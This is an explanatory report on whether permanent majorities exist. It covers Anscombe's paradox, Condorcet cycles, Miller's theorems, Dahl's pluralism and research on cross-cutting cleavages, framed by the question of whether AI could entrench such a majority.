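# Shifting coalitions and preference cycles: whether a permanent majority exists for an AI to entrench

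## What a permanent majority would be

Under majority rule, a choice between two options goes to the one that more than half of the voters prefer. A long-standing objection is that the same people may win every time. If the same 51 percent of a country wins every vote, the other 49 percent can vote but have no influence. A *permanent majority* is a group that makes up more than half of the people and wins on nearly every issue, year after year. Advanced AI adds to the worry because a majority in power might use AI systems to *entrench* its rule, which means making that rule hard to remove even after the support that created it has gone.

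Two schools of political theory give reasons to doubt that permanent majorities exist. Pluralists, who explain democratic politics as competition among many groups, hold that different people win on different issues. The political scientist Robert Dahl went further and argued that minorities rule. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how individual preferences combine into a group's decision, have shown that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. One of them, William Riker, argued that such cycles make the will of the majority incoherent. However, Miller (1983) pointed out in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that the patterns of preference pluralists credit with keeping a democracy stable are essentially the ones that, in social choice theory, make majority decisions unstable.

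### The winning side and the people on it

A *majority position* is the side of an issue that more than half of the people prefer. Every yes-or-no issue has one unless there is a tie. But there may be no majority of people who hold all the majority positions. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters.

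| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Yes wins on every issue with the support of voters 4 and 5 and one other voter, who is voter 1 on the first issue, voter 2 on the second, and voter 3 on the third. Only voters 4 and 5 win every time, and they are not a majority of the five. Voters 1, 2, and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. More than half of the voters therefore disagree with the majority position on more than half of the issues. This is known as Anscombe's paradox, which *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits to the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe.

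How many people must be on the winning side of every issue depends on the margins. If three issues each go 90 to 10, at most 30 percent of voters lost on at least one, so at least 70 percent won on all three. If the issues each go 60 to 40 instead, every voter could have lost on at least one. Anscombe's paradox also requires fairly close votes. *The Price of Majority Support* cites a rule that the paradox cannot occur when the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote.

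The gap also appears in real votes. California's ballot of November 1990 carried 28 statewide propositions. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, found that none of the about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters in their data had taken the winning side on all 28, with the winning side determined by the county's own totals. Brams and colleagues were not much surprised, since 28 yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations of answers, and anyone who skipped even one question could not match the winning combination. The definition of a permanent majority has to say "nearly every issue" because no one can be expected to be on the winning side every time when there are many issues.

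Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a stronger example, because three questions allow only eight combinations of votes. The county's voters approved the first and third measures and rejected the second, but fewer than 6 percent had voted for that combination. About 26 percent had voted yes on all three and 25 percent no on all three.

Members of a legislature can divide in the same way. In 1993 President Clinton won two votes in the US House of Representatives, on his budget in August and on the North American Free Trade Agreement in November, with largely different majorities. By the count of Brams and colleagues, 32 percent of members voted for the budget alone, 36 percent for the trade agreement alone, and only 18 percent for both. The budget had the votes of 84 percent of Democrats and no Republicans, while the trade agreement had those of 40 percent of Democrats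 and 75 percent of Republicans.

### Winning across issues and winning across years

These examples all concern breadth, or whether the same people win on many issues at about the same time. A group can have breadth without duration, or duration without breadth. A bloc might win on everything this year and fall apart before the next election. A linguistic majority might win every vote on the official language for half a century while its members disagree about taxes, schools and war, and so win and lose on those subjects like anyone else. Election totals are a poor guide to duration, because a party that takes 52 percent at five elections in a row may have drawn on five rather different sets of voters.

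Theorists of persistent minorities focus on how long one side keeps losing. *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"* (2019), a thesis on whether democracy can be fair to persistent minorities, defines them as stable groups who lose the vote continuously. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that those who equate democracy with majority rule overlook the power that numbers give, and so cannot explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face.

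A permanent majority needs both breadth and duration. A single survey can show that no majority is winning on every issue at the time, but it cannot show that a majority winning now will keep winning.

### Condorcet's cycle

The social choice theorists' claim starts from a discovery that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in the late eighteenth century. Three voters rank three options:

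| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Last choice | C | A | B |

When the group votes on two options at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C because voters 1 and 2 prefer B, and C beats A because voters 2 and 3 prefer C. This is a *preference cycle*, and it arises even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

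A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The three voters above have none. If voter 3 keeps C in first place but moves B ahead of A, the cycle disappears and B becomes the Condorcet winner, beating both A and C by two votes to one.

The cycle affects which people win as well as which options win. A different pair of voters makes up each of the three majorities, so each voter loses once. In any such cycle, every voter must lose at least once. Brams and colleagues recast the cycle as three yes-or-no questions: do you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A? A majority answers yes to each question, but nobody with a consistent ranking can answer yes to all three, because whoever prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

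### Miller's definitions

*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) turned this observation into a theorem. Miller assumes an odd number of voters who each rank three or more options without ties, so one option in every pair beats the other. In his strict sense, a *permanent winner* is a voter on the winning side of every pair, and a *permanent loser* is one on the losing side of every pair. He calls permanent winners a permanent majority if they make up more than half of the voters. He uses the term to mean breadth only, while this report uses it to include duration as well.

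The theorem is that majority preference cannot cycle if even one person is a permanent winner or a permanent loser, however large the electorate. Suppose Ann is a permanent winner. Whenever she prefers one option to another, so does the majority, so the majority ranks the options exactly as she does. Her ranking runs from top to bottom, so it contains no cycle. If Bob is a permanent loser, the majority prefers the reverse whenever he prefers one option to another. The majority's ranking is then Bob's turned upside down, which also contains no cycle. It follows that where majority preference does cycle, there are no permanent winners and no permanent losers, and the argument about permanent majorities depends on this result.

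The converse fails. Majority preference can be free of cycles although nobody is a permanent winner or a permanent loser. Miller proves it with three voters and four options:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | V | Y | Z |
| Voter 2 | Y | V | X | Z |
| Voter 3 | Z | V | Y | X |
| Majority | V | Y | X | Z |

V is everyone's second choice and beats each of the other options by two to one, so it is a Condorcet winner, and the majority ranks the options without a cycle. Yet each voter loses when V is matched against their favourite and wins when V is matched against either of the remaining options. An electorate can therefore have no voters who always win, even when majority preferences don't cycle.

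With exactly three options, the converse does hold for winners. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Any two groups that each contain more than half of the voters overlap, so at least one voter prefers both A to B and B to C. That voter therefore also prefers A to C, and is on the winning side for every pair.

Later theorists call such a person a representative voter. *Single-crossing* preferences guarantee one. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line so that, for any two options, those who prefer one are all at one end and those who prefer the other are all at the other. With an odd number of voters, the larger group always includes the person in the middle, who therefore wins every comparison. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) attributes this result to Rothstein in 1991, and *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing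 Property* (2015) adds that, with one small exception, no other restriction on preferences guarantees a representative voter. So a permanent winner in the strict sense may just be the person in the middle of the electorate. Miller himself thought the notion "not very significant politically". If a voter's favourite option is adopted, it hardly matters to her that she lost a comparison between two options that were never going to win.

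For political purposes he preferred definitions based on issues. A *universal winner* is a person who holds the majority position on every issue, and a *universal loser* is one who holds the minority position on every issue. In the five-voter table, voters 4 and 5 are universal winners and there is no universal loser. A society can also have a universal loser but no universal winner. Suppose seven voters face three issues: two vote yes, yes, no; two vote yes, no, yes; two vote no, yes, yes; and the last votes no on all three. Yes wins each issue by four to three, so the last voter loses on every issue and nobody wins on every issue.

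Unlike permanent winners, universal winners also do not rule out cycles. Suppose the five voters choose among *packages*, each of which takes a position on all three issues, and each voter prefers the package that matches more of his or her own positions. Yes-yes-yes beats yes-yes-no, because the two differ only on the third issue and yes has the majority there. For the same reason, yes-yes-no beats yes-no-no, and yes-no-no beats no-no-no. But no-no-no beats yes-yes-yes, because voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with it on two issues. The packages form a cycle, although voters 4 and 5 hold the majority position on every issue. Those two voters are not permanent winners in the strict sense, because they lose the last comparison. As long as a voter's side on one issue does not depend on how the other issues turn out, every permanent winner is also a universal winner, but not every universal winner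 is a permanent winner.

All of these definitions apply to one set of preferences at one moment. Miller uses "permanent" to mean "on every pair of options" and makes no claim about whether the same people will win next year. He also sets aside differences in power between voters and counts all majorities of the same size as equally strong.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case against a permanent majority, and against an AI's entrenching one, runs as follows.

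1. Majorities differ from issue to issue.
2. Majority preference can cycle.
3. So no permanent majority exists.
4. So an AI cannot entrench a permanent majority.

Pluralists supply the first premise and social choice theorists the second. Either premise could support step 3 without the other, but each would need a different argument and different additional assumptions.

Premise 1 leads to step 3 only if the people on the winning side change enough. Even with some turnover, a large core can still win nearly every time, as with the three issues that each went 90 to 10. The premise must also stay true over time to rule out a permanent majority forming later. Whether it does depends on how a society's divisions line up, and the answer may differ from country to country.

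Premise 2 leads to step 3 through Miller's theorem, which applies only where majorities actually cycle. The theorem also rules out only people who win every comparison, whereas a permanent majority, as defined at the start, may lose occasionally. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that cycles are common and that they prevent a group from winning even nearly all the time.

Getting from step 3 to step 4 requires a further premise, that an AI can entrench only a majority that would have lasted anyway. But entrenchment, by definition, keeps something in place after its support has gone. Someone who doubts the premise can accept everything up to step 3 and still ask what an AI might hold in place: a majority position on one issue, a whole package that won once, or the people who happened to be in office at the time.

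## Dahl's argument that minorities rule

The idea that a large and varied country is unlikely to have a permanent majority is older than pluralism. James Madison put it forward in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), a newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Madison worried about factions, groups whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the good of the community. He thought the majority could outvote a minority faction, but he relied on the size of the republic to guard against a majority faction. A large republic contains more interests than a small one, so most citizens are less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest. Even if they did, they would find it hard to discover their own strength and act together across a large territory.

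In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956; expanded edition 2013), Dahl criticized this theory. He reconstructed Madison's idea of tyranny as any severe deprivation of a natural right, but Madison never specified which rights are natural or how far a government may limit them before it becomes tyrannical. Without those definitions, nobody can tell an oppressive majority from one that has merely won a vote. Dahl also noted that Madison's reasoning applies equally to minorities and majorities, yet the *Federalist* essays treat majorities as the much greater danger.

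Dahl objected that a large population does not logically rule out a stable majority, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book. A country of 300 million can split 60 to 40 along a religious line just as a village can. The objection is correct but fairly weak, because Madison claimed only that size makes a stable majority less likely. Dahl's larger objection was that social conditions restrain both majorities and minorities more than the separation of powers does. He cited the history of many Latin American states as evidence that a constitution alone cannot prevent tyranny.

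### What counts as a polyarchy

Dahl needed a name for the systems that people ordinarily call democracies, because he thought none of them was fully democratic. He and the economist Charles Lindblom had introduced *polyarchy*, from the Greek for "rule by the many", in 1953. It refers to real systems with broad suffrage and open competition for power, which fall short of the ideal. Dahl's chapter on polyarchy defines the ideal by eight conditions:

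1. Every member votes, or does whatever else counts as expressing a preference.
2. Every vote has the same weight.
3. The option with the most votes wins.
4. Anyone who prefers an option that is not on the ballot can add it.
5. Everyone has identical information about the options.
6. Winning leaders and policies displace those with fewer votes.
7. Officials carry out the orders of the people who won election.
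8. Decisions between elections either follow from the results of the last election or meet the first seven conditions themselves.

Dahl includes the fourth condition because a dictator's plebiscite can satisfy the first three. If a peasant must either vote for the dictator or be sent to Siberia, his vote is weak evidence of what he wants.

Dahl wrote that no organisation of more than a handful of people had ever met all eight conditions. He therefore treated each condition as a scale and called systems near the top polyarchies. Nobody knew how to weigh the scales against one another, so the cut-off was arbitrary. A decade later, in *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"* (1966), Dahl guessed that the United States would rank well down a list of democracies measured this way.

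### From elections to rule by minorities

Elected leaders often claim that the people have endorsed their policies. President James Polk, defending his vetoes in 1848, argued that the president represents the whole people. Dahl denied that an election can show that voters endorse the winner's policies. Suppose 60 of 100 voters elect a candidate who promises lower taxes, higher farm prices and a peace treaty. All 60 may want all three. Or 20 may want only the tax cut, 20 only the higher farm prices and 20 only the treaty, with each group tolerating the other two promises. The candidate gets 60 votes either way, so the count does not show whether all 60 want the tax cut or only 20 do.

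On many subjects there may be no majority. Dahl and Lindblom had written that on a very large number of important decisions, only a small minority of the electorate appears to have any definite preference.

The next premise is that a politician who wants to win again has to assemble support from farmers, unions, churches, homeowners and others, because she faces rivals for the same votes and cannot count on one majority that wants one programme. Each group cares mostly about a few subjects, and many people belong to several groups. Elections and constant competition therefore increase, in Dahl's words, the "size, number, and variety of minorities whose preferences must be taken into account" (quoted in Krouse 1982, *Polyarchy & Participation*).

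Dahl concluded that many different minorities, rather than a majority or a single united minority, decide most policy in a polyarchy. Farmers may get their way on farm prices and unions on labour law. Government by many minorities distinguishes a polyarchy from a dictatorship, in which one minority governs.

The conclusion leaves the majority with some power. According to Dahl and Lindblom, if a representative part of the population can act politically, specific policies will rarely violate a broad, stable and intense preference of the majority for much longer than the time between elections. Minorities may write the details of policy, but a majority that cares enough can vote out the officials who went along with them, provided the next election takes place and is free.

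The argument is also about who controls policy, and people can get the policies they want without controlling them. Suppose the demands of farmers, unions and churches all happen to suit the same 55 percent of the population. That 55 percent would get what it wanted on nearly every issue, even though it had never organised or decided anything. To show that no permanent majority exists, Dahl would also need evidence that the demands of different minorities suit different majorities. His premises about elections and competition do not provide it.

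### A lukewarm majority and a passionate minority

Majority rule counts how many people want something but doesn't measure *intensity*, which is how much they care about it compared with other issues. If 60 of 100 residents would slightly prefer a wider road and the other 40 would lose their homes to it, the 60 win the vote.

Dahl asked whether any rule could give the decision to the minority in cases like this one without giving it to minorities in general. By Wikisum's account, he concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could. Such a rule would have to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which nobody knows how to measure, and people would have a reason to exaggerate once they knew that strong feelings counted for more. The US Senate does not solve the problem, because it gives small states extra weight whether or not their residents care more. Judicial review,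 the power of courts to strike down laws, does not solve it either, because a court can block a majority that cares a great deal as easily as one that barely cares.

Dahl thought the distribution of opinion mattered more than the rules. If most people hold views near the middle, most of the losers will find a majority decision tolerable. If two camps of about equal size hold strong and opposite views, a democracy may not survive the dispute. Dahl gave the American Civil War as an example.

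Rule by minorities eases the problem somewhat. People who care a lot about a subject are more likely to organise around it, vote on it alone, and trade their support on other subjects for help with it. But they also need money, time and contacts. The 40 residents may care more about the road than anyone else in town and still lose to a construction firm that knows the mayor.

### The agreement underneath the disputes

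Dahl relied heavily on a premise that people who retell his argument often leave out. He held that politicians and voters in a stable polyarchy broadly agree on basic values, and that this agreement removes most options before any dispute begins. For example, parties may fight over whether the top rate of income tax should be 35 or 40 percent while none of them proposes to abolish private property. The minorities that rule choose among the options that remain. Dahl used this agreement to explain why their bargaining rarely produces policies that most people find intolerable. According to Wikisum's notes, he thought American democracy would not last long without it.

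In his chapter on polyarchy, Dahl proposed that support for the eight conditions grows with the training people receive from families, schools, churches and newspapers. That training is easier where people already agree on the conditions, a relationship Dahl compared to the chicken and the egg. A society that loses some of this agreement may therefore find it harder to pass on the rest.

The premise complicates the pluralist case against a permanent majority. If most people agree on the basic values, then most people win, decade after decade, on every question those values settle. A survey of live disputes will not show this, because it leaves out the settled questions. In Dahl's picture, then, coalitions shift on the issues that reach a vote, while a large and lasting group prevails on the issues that do not. This is harmless if nearly everyone belongs to that group, but disagreements within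 the group over issues such as taxes do not help anyone outside it.

### Black Americans in the South

The American South tests the argument because its voters had real disagreements but agreed to exclude a large part of the population. In 1890, when Mississippi adopted a constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test, Black people made up about 58 percent of the state's population. Officials used these rules, backed by violence, to keep nearly all Black residents from voting. The US Commission on Civil Rights estimated that about 7 percent of eligible Black Mississippians were registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60 percent by 1967.

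White Mississippians made up almost all of the electorate, although they were a minority of the population. They could divide over railways, taxes and alcohol, with a different majority each time, but on white supremacy they were all on the winning side. Coalitions among the voters shifted much as pluralists would expect, but this gave Black residents almost no protection.

Dahl could reply that he claimed only that the American system gives any "active and legitimate group" (quoted in Krouse) a high probability of making itself heard. He acknowledged in the *Preface* that Black southerners had not been an active group until recently. But they were inactive largely because other people had forced them to be, so the qualification makes the claim true by leaving out those who most needed protection.

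A defender could instead say that Mississippi was not a polyarchy, since it failed the first condition. Dahl's later definition supports this. In *On Democracy* (1998; second edition 2015), he lists six institutions that a democratic country needs. The last is inclusive citizenship, which means that no adult permanent resident may be denied the rights that others have. He also points out that Maryland's "universal suffrage", which Tocqueville had admired in the 1830s, left out women and most African Americans. Dahl was less strict in 1956, when his chapter on polyarchy counted every state of the United States as a polyarchy, although he expressed doubt about South Africa. The stricter definition rescues the theory, but it also means that shifting coalitions protect only people who already have the vote.

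Help for Black southerners eventually came partly from outside the South. According to Democracy Paradox's *Thoughts on Robert Dahl's Polyarchy* (2021), Dahl trusted true majorities to defend marginalised groups better than the Supreme Court, the Senate or federalism, all of which Americans have used to oppress Black people. Much of the record supports this view. State governments enforced the exclusion of Black southerners, southern senators blocked civil rights bills for decades, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott* (1857) that Black Americans could not be citizens. Majorities in Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. However, the Court had already ruled against all-white primaries in 1944 and school segregation in 1954.

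Majorities have also used ballot initiatives to undo desegregation and anti-discrimination measures that minorities had won from legislatures, according to the encyclopedia article *Tyranny of the majority*. In 1964, for instance, about 65 percent of California's voters approved a measure that overturned the state's fair housing law. Someone voting on a single question doesn't need a minority's support on another bill, as a legislator may.

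### Whether the minorities are equal

E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that some minorities never get a turn in what Dahl called "government by minorities". He estimated that about 90 percent of Americans could not get into the system of organised pressure groups, and joked that its "heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". Dahl had similarly described the poor, in his chapter on polyarchy, as "triply barred" from equal control over policy by their lower political activity, their lack of resources and the constitutional checks that Madison designed.

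In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that pluralists overlooked how powerful people can keep a subject from becoming a dispute. Dahl, for example, had studied New Haven, Connecticut, by asking who prevailed in disputes over party nominations, urban redevelopment and schools. Pluralists answered that nobody can study a decision that did not happen, since an infinite number of things do not happen. Matthew Crenson partly answered this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962, although the company had done little openly to oppose a law. The comparison suggests that some groups can win without entering the bargaining.

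In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared federal policy on 1,779 proposed changes between 1981 and 2002 with the preferences of middle-income people, the preferences of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups. When they accounted for all three together, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no independent effect. Changes that one in five affluent people favoured passed about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for changes that four in five favoured.

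Critics have disputed how much this proves. The preferences of the middle and the affluent are highly correlated, so it is hard to separate their effects. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Gilens and Page reply that middle-income people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own. Mathisen and colleagues (2024), in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, report that policy in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden also follows the opinions of the affluent more closely than those of other citizens.

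The evidence fits Dahl's claim that majorities seldom control specific policies, but it fits less well with the idea that many minorities share control, since the affluent seem to have an advantage on a wide range of subjects. None of these studies can show whether the same individuals keep winning, since different people can make up the majority on each issue.

### Description and ideal

Critics also objected that Dahl's account of how democracies work became an account of how they should work. Pateman, in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), argued that theories of this kind make the existing British and American systems the democratic ideal. Krouse noted that the *Preface* says it will not judge whether the American system is desirable, but then calls the system's openness to active groups "no mean thing". More importantly, Krouse argued, Dahl presented dictatorship and polyarchy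 as the real alternatives, hardly considered a more democratic polyarchy, and warned that higher participation could bring in people with authoritarian views and weaken the basic agreement.

Dahl had already answered a similar attack in his 1966 article. He wrote that explaining how a system works is different from endorsing it, and that his eight conditions were a severe standard that every existing country failed. He called American rates of participation "deplorably low" and denied that higher participation must lead to instability. In *After the Revolution?* (1970) he recommended workplace democracy and neighbourhood government. Krouse welcomed the change but thought it broke more sharply with the *Preface* than Dahl admitted.

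Whichever of them was right about the *Preface*, Dahl's argument depends on few people having definite preferences. In an essay of the late 1950s that Krouse quotes, Dahl described organised minorities bargaining "within the context of an apathetic majority". Rule by minorities may therefore have depended partly on most people at that time and place paying little attention to politics. If a party mobilised most of the population around a single division, such as religion or race, many more people would have definite preferences, and the party's leaders would have less need to bargain with small groups.

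### Dahl's later view of majority rule

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl asked whether majority rule can be justified. He set out arguments for it and its difficulties, including that majority preference can cycle when there are more than two options. He then asked whether any other rule would do better, rather than inferring that majority decisions are meaningless. A two-thirds requirement, for example, lets a minority of just over a third keep a policy that most people want to change. Dahl found no rule that was best everywhere and thought the choice should depend on a country's circumstances.

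Dahl also rejected as spurious the dilemma of majority tyranny, in which democracy must either let a majority strip a minority of its political rights or deny the majority its right to rule. He argued that political rights are part of the democratic process, so a majority that takes them away has abandoned the process that gave its decisions authority. His argument was about what a majority may rightly do, and he granted that it might still have the power to remove those rights anyway.

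## Cross-cutting divisions and when they fail

Dahl's argument left open whether the many minorities who shape policy might all serve the same 55 percent of the people. Other pluralists thought this unlikely where a society's divisions cross one another. A *cleavage* is a lasting social division, such as religion, language, class or region. Two cleavages are *cross-cutting* when a person's side on one does not predict their side on the other, and *reinforcing* when it does. If Catholics and Protestants are equally likely to be rich, religion and class are cross-cutting. If nearly all the rich are Protestant and nearly all the poor are Catholic, the two are reinforcing, and the same people will oppose each other over both church schools and taxes.

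### Divided loyalties and future allies

The sociologist Georg Simmel observed in 1908 that modern people belong to several groups with different members, such as a church, a trade and a political party. David Truman built this into a theory of American politics in *The Governmental Process* (1951). Suppose some of a union's members own homes. If the union's leaders demand something that hurts homeowners, some of those members will lose enthusiasm or leave, so the leaders have a reason to ask for less. In *Political Man* (1960), Seymour Martin Lipset applied similar reasoning to voters. He expected a working-class Catholic in West Germany to vote for the Christian Democrats, as other Catholics did, but to be more tolerant of the Social Democrats than a middle-class Catholic.

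This first mechanism works within each person, whose loyalties conflict. A second works between groups, because opponents on one issue may later be allies on another. Catholic and Protestant farmers may oppose each other over schools and then need each other's votes on grain prices. If each side expects to need the other later, it will avoid making a lasting enemy, even if its opinions about schools aren't moderate.

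The second mechanism can do little to restrain a permanent majority that already exists. A group that can win every vote on its own never needs allies, so expected alliances give it no reason for restraint. They may still help to prevent such a majority from forming.

### Winning and losing on two issues

Miller worked out how cross-cutting opinions spread wins and losses across a population. Suppose 60 percent of people hold the majority position on each of two yes-or-no issues. If opinions on the two are independent, 36 percent of people (60 percent of 60 percent) win on both issues, and 16 percent (40 percent of 40 percent) lose on both. The other 48 percent win on one and lose on the other. If the issues reinforce each other fully, the same 60 percent win on both and the other 40 percent lose on both.

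His term *r* measures how far a population departs from independence. It is the share of people who actually win on both issues, minus the share who would win on both if opinions were independent. The total on each issue stays fixed, so adding r to the group that wins on both also adds r to the group that loses on both, and takes r from each of the two groups in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people behind the two majority positions, the four groups are:

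- win on both: p₁p₂ + r
- win on the first only: p₁(1 − p₂) − r
- win on the second only: (1 − p₁)p₂ − r
- lose on both: (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + r

No group can be smaller than zero, so with two 60 percent majorities r can run only from −0.16 to 0.24.

| | Win on both | Win on one | Lose on both | Average share of issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = −0.16 (lowest possible) | 20% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
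| r = 0 (independent) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 60% |
| r = 0.14 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| r = 0.24 (fully reinforcing) | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

At r = 0.14, the group that wins on both issues is exactly half of the population, and any higher r makes it a majority. This value of r corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.58 between the two issues.

Miller measures satisfaction as the share of issues a person wins. Average satisfaction is 60 percent in every row because each issue satisfies 60 percent of people, and r affects only how the wins are distributed among them. Miller measures the inequality by how far people are from the average. That distance is 0.29 when the issues are independent and 0.48 when they fully reinforce each other.

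More issues spread the wins further. With ten independent issues and 60 percent majorities, about 0.6 percent of people win on all ten, and about one in 10,000 loses on all ten. If "nearly every issue" means at least nine out of ten, about 5 percent of people qualify, far short of a majority. If the issues reinforce each other fully, 60 percent of people win on every issue and 40 percent lose on every issue, however many issues there are. Miller also considers a population midway between these extremes. There, about 30 percent would win on all ten issues and 20 percent would lose on all ten.

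The size of each majority also matters. With two independent issues, the people who win on both are a majority whenever each winning position has more than about 71 percent support. With ten independent issues, the figure is about 93 percent. Cross-cutting opinions therefore give little protection to a small group that disagrees with nearly everyone else.

A negative r, where people who win on one issue tend to lose on the other, looks even better for losers. Miller doubted that this pattern could hold across many issues. He argued that if issue 2 is opposed in this way to both issue 1 and issue 3, then 1 and 3 must reinforce each other. This is true only when the opposition is strong. In the earlier example of seven voters and three issues, every pair of issues has an r of about −0.04. Yet the seventh voter loses on all three, so a negative r on every pair does not guarantee that every voter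 wins on at least one issue.

The calculation also counts every issue equally. Someone who wins on nine questions about parks and parking but loses on whether her children can be taught in their own language scores 90 percent. And r can change even if support for every position stays the same, since a party, a church or an AI system might change who holds which opinion.

### An experiment with surnames in Mali

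Mali has many ethnic groups, but in the 2000s its parties did not form along ethnic lines, and ethnicity was a poor predictor of how people voted. One proposed explanation is *cousinage*, a system of alliances between families with particular surnames. A Keita and a Coulibaly who have never met can trade a standard set of jokes. The Keita are Malinké and the Coulibaly are Bambara, so the tie between them crosses an ethnic line.

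In *Natural and Field Experiments*, Dunning (2008) published the design of an experiment on cousinage before seeing the main results. He and Lauren Harrison filmed two actors giving the same campaign speech in Bambara, the common language of the capital, Bamako. They recruited viewers across the city's neighbourhoods, asked for their surnames, and randomly varied what they told each viewer about the politician's surname. The name could come from the viewer's own ethnic group or another, and it could belong to a joking cousin or not. Some viewers heard no surname, and others heard their own. Everyone then rated the speech and the speaker.

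Classifying cousins was the hard part, because Malians themselves disagree about many pairs of surnames. In early trials, viewers identified the politician's ethnic group from the surname alone 75 percent of the time, but they made more mistakes about who was a cousin. Dunning and Harrison therefore interviewed local informants and used only cousin pairs that nearly everyone recognises. Their final list covered more than 200 surnames.

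Dunning and Harrison (2009), in *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting*, report that a shared ethnic group and a cousinage tie each made a politician's promises more credible, and that neither tie dominated the other. In the published version (2010), they conclude that cousinage helps explain why ethnicity played a fairly minor part in Malian politics.

Each viewer heard a randomly assigned surname, so the experiment is good evidence that the tie affects how people judge a politician. It is weaker evidence about national elections, because the viewers were a convenience sample from one city, with too few women, and were judging a stranger who was not on any ballot. Guinea also has cousinage, but voters in its 2010 presidential run-off between a Malinké and a Fulani candidate divided largely along ethnic lines.

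Group size may explain some of the difference between countries. Dunning describes a study by Daniel Posner (2004) of the Chewa and the Tumbuka, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. The cultural differences between them are the same in both countries, but in Malawi they are political rivals, and many say they would not vote for or marry a member of the other group, while in Zambia they are allies. Posner argues that each group in Malawi is large enough to be worth mobilising by itself. In Zambia, which is larger, each is too small to win much alone, so politicians appeal to both as easterners. If Posner is right, whether a division matters politically depends partly on how much support it takes to win.

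### Civil war as a test

Most cross-country research on cross-cutting divisions has asked whether they prevent civil war. In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, Selway (2010) used national opinion surveys to measure how far ethnicity and religion cut across each other in each country. His index uses Cramér's V, a statistic that is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when they match completely. In Sri Lanka, for example, most Sinhalese are Buddhist and most Tamils are Hindu, so the two divisions largely reinforce each other. Selway found that the relationship between cross-cutting and the outbreak of civil war depended on how ethnically fragmented the country was.

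Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, extended the work to class and region, using data from over 100 countries. They estimated that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion all cut across ethnicity. They argue that these cross-cutting divisions make it harder for rebel leaders to recruit, because potential fighters are less likely to identify with an ethnic cause, leaders have less social control over them, and members of the ethnic group communicate less with one another.

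There are several reasons for caution about the measurements. Survey organisations may avoid countries that have recently been at war, although Selway's data go back far enough to reduce the problem. He also grants that where ethnicity and religion are almost inseparable, as in Malaysia, it is unclear whether a score for how they cross means anything. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that lists of civil wars also differ, because researchers disagree about when one war ends and another begins, and about whether to count each pair of combatants separately. Selway checked his results against several lists.

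Cramér's V also has no sign, so it gives the same score to positive and negative values of Miller's r that are the same size. It could not distinguish a country where the ethnic majority is also on the winning side of a second question from one where the ethnic minority is, even though the minority's position is very different in the two countries.

Civil war is also a poor measure of whether one group always wins, because dominated groups may lack the resources to mobilize. According to *Cleavage Types and Conflict in Multiethnic States*, extremely unequal states founded by colonial settlers have had fewer and less deadly ethnic civil wars than other multiethnic countries, though more peaceful protest.

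Houle, Kenny and Park (2019), in *The Structure of Ethnic Inequality and Ethnic Voting*, argue that when ethnic and class divisions coincide, members of different groups have separate social networks, and politicians find it easier to organise voters by ethnicity. Once voters form ethnic blocs, as *King Makers* describes, a whole group is either in power or out of it, and the losing group may get nothing.

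### Conflicted voters who stay at home

Lipset expected divided loyalties to make a working-class Catholic more open to the other side, but they can also lead a person not to vote. In *The People's Choice* (1944), a study of voters in Erie County, Ohio, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that people under conflicting pressures decided late and lost interest in the campaign.

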